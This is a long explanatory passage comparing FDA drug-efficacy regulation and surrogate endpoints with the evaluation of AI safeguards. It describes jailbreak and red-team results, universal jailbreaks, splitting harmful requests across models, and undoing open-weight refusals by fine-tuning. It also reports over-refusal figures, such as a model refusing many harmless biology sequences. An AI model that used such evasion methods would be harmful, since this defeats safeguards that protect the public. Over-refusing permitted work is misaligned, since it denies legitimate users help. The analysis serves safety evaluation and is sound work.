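The FDA turned its objection to products like Panalba into a general rule that a company selling a fixed combination of drugs must show that the product works and that each ingredient contributes to the claimed effect. For example, the diet pill Dexamyl combined the appetite suppressant Dexedrine with a barbiturate meant to reduce its side effects. A trial of Dexamyl against a placebo could have succeeded even if the barbiturate did nothing, because Dexedrine might have produced the entire benefit. The manufacturer, Smith, Kline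 & French, therefore ran five trials comparing Dexamyl with Dexedrine alone. Similarly, if a developer adds a filter to a model that already refuses most harmful requests, testing the two together cannot show whether the filter contributes anything.

### When must the FDA hold a hearing?

The 1962 law entitled companies to an "opportunity for hearing" before the FDA withdrew an approval. Formal hearings take a long time, and the FDA was questioning thousands of drugs. Its rules therefore denied a hearing to companies that could not produce any evidence that appeared to meet the standard for adequate and well-controlled studies.

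Hynson, Westcott & Dunning challenged this practice over Lutrexin, its drug for premature labour and other conditions. The FDA had criticised the drug's studies in the 1950s. A panel had rated it "possibly effective", according to the Fourth Circuit's *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972). The FDA refused Hynson a hearing and withdrew approval, but the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled that the company should have one.

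The case reached the U.S. Supreme Court, which in June 1973 upheld the FDA's procedure but ruled that Hynson was entitled to its hearing. The Court held that the FDA may deny a hearing when a company's own submission clearly shows that the company has no evidence meeting the standard. Such a company would be bound to lose, and the justices had no doubt that the FDA could never finish its work if it had to hold a hearing for every questionable drug.

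The Court limited this power to rules precise enough to apply just by reading the study. Anyone can see whether a report includes a summary of its methods of analysis, but deciding whether the patients were "suitable" takes judgement, so the FDA might have to hold a hearing before rejecting a study on that ground. A majority of the justices thought that Hynson had submitted enough to deserve a hearing, but they did not decide that Lutrexin worked. They disagreed about the evidence, and the opinion does not explain why they found it sufficient for a hearing.

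The effectiveness requirement applied to "new drugs", and a drug stopped being new once experts generally recognised it as safe and effective. Hynson wanted to prove that recognition with doctors' testimony, but the Court held that experts' agreement counts only if it rests on substantial evidence. A company therefore needs controlled studies whether it argues that its drug meets the requirement or that the drug is exempt from it.

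Justice Lewis Powell agreed that Hynson should get a hearing but doubted that the FDA's procedure was fair. He pointed out that doctors had used Lutrexin for two decades and that qualified experts supported it. He warned that an agency eager to remove useless drugs could also remove useful ones.

The Dexamyl case gave some support to his concern about fairness. Smith, Kline & French submitted its five trials in July 1973. The FDA closed the record two weeks later, offered no criticism of the trials for three years and then rejected them without a hearing. In *Smithkline Corporation v. Food and Drug Administration* (1978), the D.C. Circuit judges complained that they had only the FDA's untested conclusions and lawyers' arguments to go on, which left them reviewing the decision "on the basis of faith alone". Refusing a hearing is harder to defend when a company has run blinded trials and the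 dispute is over their quality than when it has submitted only testimonials.

### How one decision could cover many copies

A grandfather clause in the 1962 law exempted drugs that were already on sale and that experts recognised as safe, provided no application covered them. Companies selling copies argued that they qualified because they had never filed applications. If they had been right, the company that had followed the rules and filed an application would have had to prove that its drug worked, while its competitors could have gone on selling the same drug without proof.

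USV Pharmaceutical, for example, sold nine products containing a compound from citrus fruit, seven with applications and two without. In the company's case, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that an original drug's application also covered its copies, so the copies had to meet the same standard. In *Hynson*, decided the same day, the Court allowed the FDA to deal with a drug and all its copies in a single proceeding, as long as every manufacturer had a chance to be heard. If the FDA had needed to sue each company separately, companies could have kept selling the drug until they were sued.

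Treating drugs as a class could also help manufacturers. One example, reported in the trade publication Pink Sheet, was Neo-Synalar, which combined the antibiotic neomycin with a corticosteroid, a type of anti-inflammatory drug. The FDA accepted two adequate studies of Neo-Synalar as evidence for other creams, ointments and lotions that combined neomycin with an effective corticosteroid. It reasoned that no one corticosteroid was unique in its benefits or harms. A class decision depends on that kind of reasoning being right, because a product that differs in some important way from the one studied may behave differently.

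### How many drugs failed?

Published figures for DESI look contradictory. The FDA gives several in a set of anniversary posters, *Creating a Mandate for Drug Safety, Lacking a Mandate for Drug Efficacy*, and the Supreme Court gave others in *Hynson*. The last row of this table gives a widely repeated tally of the outcome by 1984.

| Stage | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Panels, according to the Supreme Court | About 16,500 claims | 70% lacked substantial evidence |
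| Panels, according to the FDA | About 16,000 approved uses | 40% rated below "effective" |
| Panels, according to the Supreme Court | About 4,000 drugs | 434 effective for every claim |
| Panels, according to the FDA | About 3,400 formulations | 12% effective for every claim |
| FDA decisions by 1984 | 3,443 products | 2,225 effective, 1,051 not effective, 167 pending |

Some of these agree better than they seem to. The 434 fully effective drugs are 12% of the roughly 3,700 drugs in the Academy's reports. The 1984 tally also fits the FDA's statement that about a third of the drugs were ineffective, since 1,051 is 32% of the products with a decision. (The FDA says the programme was 98% complete by then, while the tally implies 95%.)

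Only 12% of drugs passed at first but about two-thirds passed in the end, mainly because the final test was less strict. To be among the 12%, a drug had to be effective for everything on its label, whereas the FDA's final decisions required only one effective use. A drug with four claims and good evidence for one of them would fail the first test and pass the second, although its maker would have to drop the other three claims. Some companies also produced better evidence after the panels had reported. A count of removals misses DESI's effect on what companies could say about many drugs that stayed on the market.

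The 70% and 40% figures are harder to reconcile because both count claims. Perhaps the Supreme Court's figure counts "effective, but" claims as unsupported and the FDA's does not. The 40% figure is probably less reliable, since the FDA's posters apply it to drugs in one place and to their uses in another.

### Why it took so long

The FDA had all the panels' reports by April 1969 but had published fewer than half by December 1970. The commissioner had expected to release them all by July 1971, but in February 1972 the FDA had still not evaluated 814 of them. In August 1972, Judge Bryant of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in favour of the American Public Health Association and other plaintiffs, who had sued the FDA over the delay.

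The judge found that the FDA was extending the two-year grace period Congress had set. After concluding that drugs did not meet the standard, the agency was giving their makers up to a year to find more evidence, though the companies had known about the requirement for at least four years. It had left drugs on the market even when their makers had not asked for a hearing, and companies that had asked were still waiting a year and a half later. The judge ruled that the FDA had to release the remaining reports and that the court should set a deadline for finishing the review.

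The FDA had meanwhile moved over-the-counter drugs into a separate programme, so it never rated the 260 panel reports on them. The new programme was a much larger job, covering 200,000 to 300,000 products. Congress's audit office, the GAO, later published a report titled *FDA's Approach to Reviewing Over-the-Counter Drugs Is Reasonable, but Progress Is Slow*.

Even for prescription drugs, the 98% completion figure for 1984 is somewhat misleading. That year, an FDA list of unapproved products included an estimated 1,800 prescription products still under DESI review, according to Citeline's *FDA's List of Drugs Marketed Without Approved NDAs* (new drug applications). Most were the copies, which the agency still had to deal with after deciding about the originals.

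The last cases have taken far longer. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists five final decisions from 2020 to 2022. One, from April 2022, has a docket dating from 1975 and concerned a group of drugs that included combinations of an antispasmodic and a sedative. Six proceedings remain open, including those on amphetamines, long-acting nitroglycerin and Donnatal, a combination of an antispasmodic and a barbiturate. Under FDA policy, these drugs may stay on the market until the agency decides.

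That policy reverses the usual incentive. A company with a new drug loses sales every month that it lacks proof, so it has a strong reason to run good trials quickly, whereas a company with an old drug keeps its sales for as long as the dispute lasts. Upjohn's products stayed on the market for about 14 months between the FDA's proposal to remove them and the court's decision, which at their usual rate meant around $35 million in sales.

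The FDA's best decisions reduced the number of separate disputes. It used outside experts to review thousands of drugs in about three years, dealt with copies of the same drug together, and refused hearings to companies whose only evidence was testimonials. These measures worked only because companies had the burden of proof. If the FDA had needed to prove that each drug was ineffective, it would have had to run the missing trials itself.

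The FDA made its task harder by defining an adequate study only after the panels had finished. A court then blocked the first version of the rules because the agency had not given proper notice. Clear rules in 1964 would have given companies time to run the right trials and fewer grounds to sue.

But better rules would not have removed the reward for delay. Congress could have removed it by setting a date on which every unproven drug had to leave the market unless its maker was running a qualifying study. Some useful drugs would have disappeared too, particularly old and cheap ones whose makers did not think a trial was worth the cost. A regulator reviewing AI safeguards already in use would also have to decide what happens to a model while evidence for its safeguards is missing.

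## When can a test score stand in for harm prevented?

Researchers running a controlled trial have to choose what to measure. Patients want to avoid strokes and live longer, but strokes and deaths may take years to occur, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure. A measurement used in place of the outcome that matters is called a surrogate endpoint.

Nearly all published scores for AI safeguards are surrogates too, because a developer can count blocked requests but not prevented attacks. Medicine has used surrogates for decades, and only some of them correctly predicted whether a treatment helped patients.

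### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with many extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and the FDA approved two of them, encainide and flecainide, on that evidence. Many doctors assumed that the drugs would also save lives.

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial to check. The researchers recruited heart attack survivors whose extra beats caused mild symptoms or none. Each patient first tried one or more of the drugs. Patients whose extra beats fell by at least 80% entered the main trial, where the researchers randomly assigned them to stay on the drug that had worked or take a placebo.

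The drugs had therefore already succeeded on the surrogate measure before the main trial began. In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving patients encainide and flecainide because too many were dying. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). A third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial until 1991. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of the 665 patients taking it died, compared with 3 of the 660 not taking it.

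The likely explanation is that a damaged heart produces extra beats and is also prone to stop. Suppressing the beats left the damage in place, and the drugs could also set off fatal rhythms. A doctor in ordinary practice would have struggled to notice this harm, because some heart attack survivors die whatever drugs they take.

### What validates a surrogate?

*Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging parameters as surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* lists three kinds of evidence recommended in international guidance for drug trials. The surrogate should have a plausible biological link to the outcome, studies of patients should show that it predicts the outcome, and clinical trials should show that a treatment's effect on the surrogate corresponds to its effect on the outcome. Doctors had the first two kinds of evidence when they began relying on extra heartbeats as a surrogate. The trial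 tested for the third kind and found that the drugs reduced extra heartbeats but increased deaths.

To get the third kind, statisticians usually collect many trials and treat each as one data point. They record how much each trial's treatment changed the surrogate and the outcome. If the treatments that changed the surrogate most also changed the outcome most, the surrogate is useful for predicting how a similar treatment will affect the outcome.

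A surrogate can fail as a stand-in for survival even when it predicts very well which patients will survive. Breast cancer patients whose tumours disappear completely after drug treatment before surgery live longer than other patients. But *Timing and extent of response in colorectal cancer* reports that when researchers compared treatments across randomised trials, the effect on complete response accounted for only 9% of the effect on long-term prognosis. Perhaps patients who respond completely tend to have cancers with a better outlook anyway.

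The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter test in 1989, under which a surrogate must capture the treatment's entire effect on the outcome. The heart drugs would have failed it because they also affected survival in a way that the count of extra beats did not capture. The test is hard to apply in practice because, as *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* explains, a single trial usually has too little statistical power to verify that a surrogate passes.

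Blood pressure has been a much more reliable stand-in. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for researchers planning trials, cites a meta-analysis of randomised trials in its example for systolic blood pressure. The meta-analysis linked treatments' effects on blood pressure to their effects on cardiovascular events and deaths. The checklist's example for pulse wave velocity, a measure of how stiff the arteries are, cites only a correlation with heart disease and death.

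Strong trial evidence also supports using LDL cholesterol as a stand-in, at least for statins. In a Scandinavian trial published in 1994, simvastatin lowered LDL cholesterol by about 35% in patients with heart disease. Over roughly five years, 182 of the 2,221 patients on the drug died, compared with 256 of the 2,223 on placebo. A later drug, torcetrapib, lowered LDL by about 25% and greatly raised HDL, the so-called good cholesterol. Pfizer stopped its trial of about 15,000 patients in 2006, and the final count was 93 deaths with the drug and 59 without it. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, which may have contributed to the extra deaths.

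So even a well-supported surrogate may be valid for one type of treatment and misleading for another. Similarly, if researchers ever showed that using filters to lower an AI system's attack success rate reduced harm, they would still have to check whether lowering it with refusal training did too.

### Accelerated approval and its follow-up studies

Regulators sometimes accept a surrogate before anyone has validated it. The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, largely because AIDS patients were dying while researchers waited to count deaths in trials. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious illness if the drug improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run confirmatory trials, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if those trials fail.

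In a 2024 *JAMA* study, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff examined 46 cancer uses that had received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017, all with at least five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them (43%). Yet the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, at least nine of them without a confirmatory trial showing either benefit. Companies had withdrawn another ten, and the remaining seven were still unresolved. The 26 uses without a demonstrated benefit may have helped some patients, since an inconclusive trial can miss a real benefit, but patients took many of these drugs for years without anyone knowing whether they worked.

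Withdrawing a drug can also be slow. The FDA approved Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, in 2011 because fewer of the women who took it gave birth before 37 weeks, which was a substitute for the outcome that mattered, the babies' health. In 2019 a confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women found no reduction in premature births and no benefit for the babies. The drug stayed on the market until April 2023. Its maker had the same incentive to delay as companies under DESI. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants this kind of approval.

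### How safeguard scores can improve without reducing harm

The usual scores for AI safeguards are the refusal rate (the share of harmful requests a model declines), the attack success rate (the share of attempts to get harmful output that succeed despite the safeguards) and the detection rate (the share of harmful uses monitoring catches). All of these scores have a plausible link to harm, which is the first kind of evidence in the drug guidance. No collection of trials seems to exist that could supply the third kind.

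A simplified calculation shows what such scores leave out. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for help with an attack. The number of attacks that a filter prevents is roughly

1,000 × b × (1 − d) × v

where b is the share of people the filter stops, d is the share of those who then find equally good help elsewhere, and v is how much the help raises a person's chance of carrying out the attack. A safeguard score estimates only b.

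Suppose the filter stops 90% of these people, half of those it stops find help elsewhere, and the help adds two percentage points to a person's chance of success. The filter then prevents about nine attacks. A year later, the improved filter stops 99%, but a rival has released an equally capable model without safeguards, and 95% of the blocked users switch to it. The filter now prevents about one attack, almost 90% fewer than before, even though its score is far better because only 10 people get past it instead of 100.

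The term d stands for displacement. Anthropic's repair of the Fable 5 filter probably had little effect for this reason, since other models could find the same software flaws. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, suggest that refusals may even encourage displacement, because a determined user can easily recognise one as a safety measure and look for another route. They think a plausible but wrong answer might be a better deterrent. An answer like that could count as a failure in a test of refusal rates. (It could also mislead a legitimate researcher, which is a strong reason not to adopt the idea.)

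Displacement can also weaken access limits. Some developers of specialised AI tools for biology keep part of the method or data secret, partly to prevent misuse. In *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a test of whether general-purpose coding agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. If they can, withholding a tool may do little to prevent misuse.

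Displacement is rarely complete, because some people blocked by one model give up and others end up with a worse one. The amount of displacement also depends on what other companies do. A filter on one of five equally good models may prevent almost no harm, while the same filter on all five could prevent a great deal. A competitor's decision can therefore change the value of a safeguard score, whereas a patient's blood pressure reading means the same thing whatever drugs other people take.

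Attackers can also split a harmful request into harmless parts, as the car thief in the earlier example did with two conversations. If the test prompts are all openly harmful, a developer can raise its model's refusal rate on them to 100% without stopping anyone who does this. An attacker may also send each part to a different company's model, so that no single developer can see the whole plan.

Finally, v can be close to zero, because blocking an answer prevents little harm if the answer is wrong or the user lacks the skill or equipment to act on it.

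Some scores do not even give a reliable value for b. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) tested six combinations of an AI model and an added control on biology questions, and two met its main criteria. Both used a version of Claude Opus that already blocked dual-use questions 55.3 percentage points more often than matched harmless ones before the control was added. One control reduced that margin by 4.3 points, and the other left it unchanged. Anyone looking only at the final score would have credited the controls with the model's own behaviour.

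*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that scores on many safety benchmarks improve as models become more generally capable. A developer could therefore report better safety scores with each new model even if its safeguards contributed nothing to the improvement.

### What uplift studies have found

An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. It comes closer to the outcome than a refusal rate because it tests what people can do with the system's answers. It provides evidence about v in the calculation above.

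Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest laboratory trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants tried to learn techniques needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence, practising on a harmless virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructor or written protocol. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

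Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). This was surprising because the models had done well on written tests. According to the evaluation group METR (2026), OpenAI's o3, which participants could use, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Both groups of novices rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

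The trial does not show that AI was useless, because so few people finished that the results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group to succeed. At the rate they saw, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. There were also signs of a modest benefit. For example, 68.8% of the AI group grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

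The result may already be out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. For one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that they lacked manual skill. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on work could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29). The models had often given bad advice, and 2026 models no longer make some of those mistakes. Blocking the newer models' answers could therefore prevent much more harm than blocking answers in 2025, which might have prevented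 very little.

Computer-based tasks have shown larger effects. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% among people using only the internet and over 17% among people who also had AI. The benefit disappeared in one exercise on designing a virus, perhaps because everyone received the key scientific paper at the start. Uplift depends on what the comparison group has, so giving that group poor resources can exaggerate it.

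AISI also reported a large effect in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). People without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus if they had AI, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. However, writing a protocol is easier than carrying one out, and most of Hong's novices failed in the laboratory. A smaller laboratory pilot at Los Alamos, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared novices with and without AI on a real task, but it had only about ten people, too few to settle whether AI helps.

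The study with the most participants is Amazon's *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), in which 527 non-experts were asked to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used only the internet, another used an unreleased Amazon model, and a third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Specialists rated the plans without knowing who had used AI, and nobody carried out any part of a plan.

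An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the rating scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this test. But in each of the four fields, the specialists found expert-level instruction in between 19% and 69% of the plans written with AI. A developer that counted blocked expert-level answers would have claimed success in all four fields, though the study confirmed uplift in only one.

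### Did anyone compare the same model with and without safeguards?

Most of these studies compare people who have AI with people who do not, which measures the model's effect. To test a safeguard, researchers would have to give one group the model with the safeguard and another group the same model without it.

Hong and colleagues used models with their safety classifiers switched off. Their trial therefore helps show how dangerous an unfiltered model is, but not how much a filter would reduce the danger. It would also have been a poor setting for testing a filter, because no safeguard can measurably reduce a model's help with a task if the model gives no measurable help to begin with.

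Zhang and colleagues left the models' safeguards on. They report that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them, and conclude that current safeguards hardly hinder this kind of use. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond their evidence. They had no group using the same models without safeguards, and such a group might have scored much higher than 17%. Participants were also answering benchmark questions, many of which may not have looked harmful enough to trigger a refusal.

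The Amazon study comes closer. After finding radiological uplift, the company trained the model on examples aimed at the problem and updated its content filter. Gupta and colleagues say that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they tested it again, but they give no figures for the second test, so readers can't tell whether uplift fell a lot or only from just above the threshold to just below it. Because uplift had to be statistically significant to count, a second test with fewer participants would have been easier to pass even if the safeguards had changed nothing. Amazon also made both changes before retesting, so the result could not show which of them had worked.

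None of the controlled studies from 2025 and 2026 described here includes a published randomised comparison of one model with and without its safeguards. Earlier assessments by OpenAI and Anthropic do not provide one either. Gupta and colleagues describe those assessments as relying on experts' qualitative judgements, without randomisation or a control group.

### Harms too rare to count

The heart researchers could measure deaths directly because deaths were common, with about one placebo patient in 29 dying within ten months. Some AI harms, such as fraud, may also be frequent enough to count, but the harms that worry developers most are too rare.

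Suppose that without a safeguard there is a 1% chance each year of a catastrophic attack using AI, and that the safeguard halves it. The chance of ten years without an attack is then about 90% without the safeguard and 95% with it, so ten years without an attack would be almost no evidence that the safeguard works. By the usual formula for comparing two rates, researchers would need about 4,700 years of observation with the safeguard and another 4,700 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They also could not ethically turn off the safeguard for some dangerous users to make the comparison.

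Drug regulators have a similar problem with treatments for anthrax, nerve agents and other rare but deadly threats. Researchers can't deliberately expose people to anthrax, and natural cases are too few for a trial. In 2002 the FDA adopted the Animal Rule, which lets it approve such drugs based on well-controlled animal studies when human trials of effectiveness would be unethical and field trials are not feasible. Companies must still test the drug's safety in people.

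The rule sets four conditions. Scientists must understand reasonably well how the poison or disease causes harm and how the drug prevents it. Usually, the drug must work in more than one animal species whose response is likely to predict the human response. The studies must measure something closely related to the benefit people want, generally survival or the prevention of serious illness. And there must be enough data on how the drug behaves in animals and people to choose an effective human dose.

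The FDA used the rule in 2012 to approve raxibacumab, an antibody for inhaled anthrax. In the main studies, 44% of treated rabbits and 64% of treated monkeys survived, while all the animals given a placebo died. The studies used animals rather than people, but the researchers directly compared deaths with and without the drug.

AI researchers use harmless laboratory tasks in a similar way. Because nobody could let novices practise on a dangerous virus, Hong's participants worked with one that does not cause disease. Such a task is only useful if success at it predicts success at the harmful task, and researchers cannot check this directly. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking instead whether performance on one safe task predicts performance on other, similar tasks. For example, developers could be required to show that it explains more than 25% of the variation. That is a low bar, since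 almost three-quarters of the variation could remain unexplained. Researchers would also still have to extrapolate from safe tasks to a real attack, which is the hardest step.

The Animal Rule also requires the company to study the drug in patients if an attack or outbreak ever makes that feasible and ethical.

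## How well do refusal training and filters hold up when tested?

The cheapest way to test a safeguard is to send it a fixed list of harmful requests and count how many get through. Real attackers change their approach when blocked, so developers also pay people to attack their systems for days or weeks, a practice called red-teaming. Safeguards with near-perfect scores on fixed tests have often failed against testers who adapt.

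A useful test also counts how many harmless requests the safeguard refuses (over-refusal), because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

### Refusal training

Refusal training alone does poorly against prompts designed to get around it. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic researchers sent 10,000 computer-generated prompts of this kind to a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had refusal training but no filters, and 86% succeeded. That model dates from 2024, and developers have since improved their training methods.

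In its December 2025 report, AISI said that models had answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak, and that basic jailbreaks anyone could find worked on some recent systems. AISI tests whole systems, so its results do not separate the effects of refusal training from those of filters.

AISI found little sign that more capable models resist attacks better. It compared models' scores on a hard science test with how well they withstood attacks from a public competition, and capability explained less than 10% of the variation in robustness. By contrast, the earlier research that Vaccaro and colleagues cited found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general capability. Benchmarks and human attacks may measure different things. According to AISI, robustness depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into its defences.

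Over-refusal also varies a great deal between models. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test in which researchers asked three Claude models to screen a fixed set of biological sequences for hazards, some of them toxins and the rest harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of the toxins but only 6.6% of the harmless sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5 engaged with every sequence.

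The difference between Sonnet and Opus on toxins is small enough that it could be chance, but the difference on harmless sequences is far too large to be chance. Comparing the two models only on toxins would have missed the difference that mattered most to a legitimate biologist. It is also unclear whether refusing a toxin was the right response here, since screening sequences for toxins is defensive work.

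### Models that anyone can download

Refusal training is weakest in open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) people can download. Users can train these models further, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo a model's refusals. Users can also switch off any filter that came with the model. AISI's experts got past the safeguards on open-weight models very quickly, in about the same time as they took with the less well defended closed models. Developers cannot fix a weakness in copies that people have already downloaded.

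Some developers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing certain material from its training data. AISI has seen early evidence that this can work without damaging useful abilities, though it is unclear how precisely developers can target the removal. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a model may still infer dangerous facts from harmless ones, and that a user can supply the missing knowledge in a prompt or through further training. Developers can also try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, but other people may be able to reverse this with modest effort.

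A high refusal rate at release is weak evidence that a downloadable model is safe, because people can modify the model after they download it. The test would have to cover what they can do with the modified version.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published more than most developers about how its filters perform. It calls them Constitutional Classifiers because it generates their training examples from a "constitution", a list of rules about what to allow and block. In a 2025 study, adding the filters cut the success rate of 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%.

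But the filters refused 0.38% of real users' queries and added 23% to the cost of running the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, also at Anthropic, wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that these drawbacks had made the system hard to deploy. They tested a rebuilt version of the original design and three newer ones.

The testers, working for cash rewards, had to find a universal jailbreak that would make the model answer eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models graded the answers against a list of points that a full answer would contain. An answer counted as harmful if it covered at least half as many points as an answer from a model without safeguards. The researchers called an attack "high-risk" if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

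| Filter design | Attempts | High-risk attacks found | Computing cost (original design = 100) | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for inputs and outputs (original design) | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads each output together with its input | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| A small filter that passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
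| A probe that passes suspicious exchanges to a larger filter | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The probe in the last design is a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity, which the model produces anyway, so the probe needs almost no extra compute. It checked every exchange and sent about 5.5% of them to the larger filter, and the system then combined the two scores. If the original design in the table used about as much compute as the one from 2025, the newest adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

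The fall in cost is the clearest result. The evidence that the newest design is also the most robust is weaker than the table suggests. At the original design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk attacks on average, with one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between some rounds, and the filters protected different models.

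Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the newest design. Only one attack was high-risk, and it took 30 hours to find. No attack got detailed enough answers to all eight questions, whereas four attacks on the original design had got answers to all eight, after an average of 27 hours' work.

A universal jailbreak can exist even if a bounty programme fails to find one. Nobody in the programme found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions against the third design in the table, but expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Results like these depend on who is attacking and what resources they have.

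An attack that gets past a filter may also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that one attack lowered Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, from 74.2% to 49%. Another lowered it to 32.3%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A developer that counted both attacks as equally successful would overstate the danger of the second. However, AISI says its universal jailbreaks extracted information almost as accurate as that from a similar model without safeguards, so developers can't rely on attackers getting bad answers.

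### How many harmless requests does a filter block?

Even at a refusal rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, almost all refusals may be mistakes because dangerous requests are so rare.

Suppose a service receives 10 million queries, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter that refuses 0.05% of all queries blocks 5,000. Even if it catches all 100 dangerous queries, 98% of the queries it blocks are harmless. At the 2025 refusal rate of 0.38%, it would block 38,000, and more than 99.7% would be harmless. Refusals also affect some users more than others. A virologist will trigger a biology filter far more often than someone planning a holiday.

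A developer can catch more attacks by making a filter stricter, but how many more depends on the filter. *Conf-Guard* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's downloadable filter, on one set of attacks. When set to refuse 1% of harmless requests, the filter let through about 99% of the attacks. At 15%, it let through about 65%. The researchers' own method, built on the same filter, let through 63% at the 15% setting, or 57% when it also checked the model's responses. The margins of error are around ten percentage points, so those improvements could be due to chance.

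Llama Guard 3 was at a disadvantage in this test because it did not have the earlier part of the conversation. Anthropic's filters also had an easier task in one respect, since they covered only weapons capable of mass casualties. AISI notes that misuse may be easier to block without hindering other users when similar requests have few innocent uses. A filter for cyberattacks, by contrast, has to distinguish attacks from the work of people who test their own employers' networks.

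### How much effort does it take to defeat the safeguards?

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, so it also measures how long its experts need to find one. In tests of biological safeguards on two leading models released six months apart, that time rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The experts broke the older model with a publicly known weakness but had to develop a new attack for the newer one.

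AISI links this kind of progress to several changes that companies made, including better refusal training, filters such as Constitutional Classifiers, and faster repair of known jailbreaks. The comparison covers only two models and can't show how much each change contributed. AISI found much less progress at some other companies and outside biology. Even a single model could take much longer to break for biological requests than for others.

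Later tests found a similar gap between companies. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Its testers found no universal jailbreak costing less than about $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300, and $24 was enough in Grok's weakest area. FAR.AI tested all four models under the same conditions in July 2026, so this comparison is fairer than one based on companies' own reports.

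The $24 figure matters more than the $14,000 one if an attacker can choose among all four models and the cheaper model is capable enough for the attack. This is the displacement problem from the earlier calculation.

Hours and dollars come closer to measuring harm than a block rate does, because they measure how hard it is for an attacker to get past a safeguard. But they still measure the safeguard's performance rather than the harm it prevents. A cost of $14,000 might stop a teenager with a grudge, but a ransomware gang could treat it as a business expense. AISI itself cautions that a model's compliance with a harmful request may not indicate risk.

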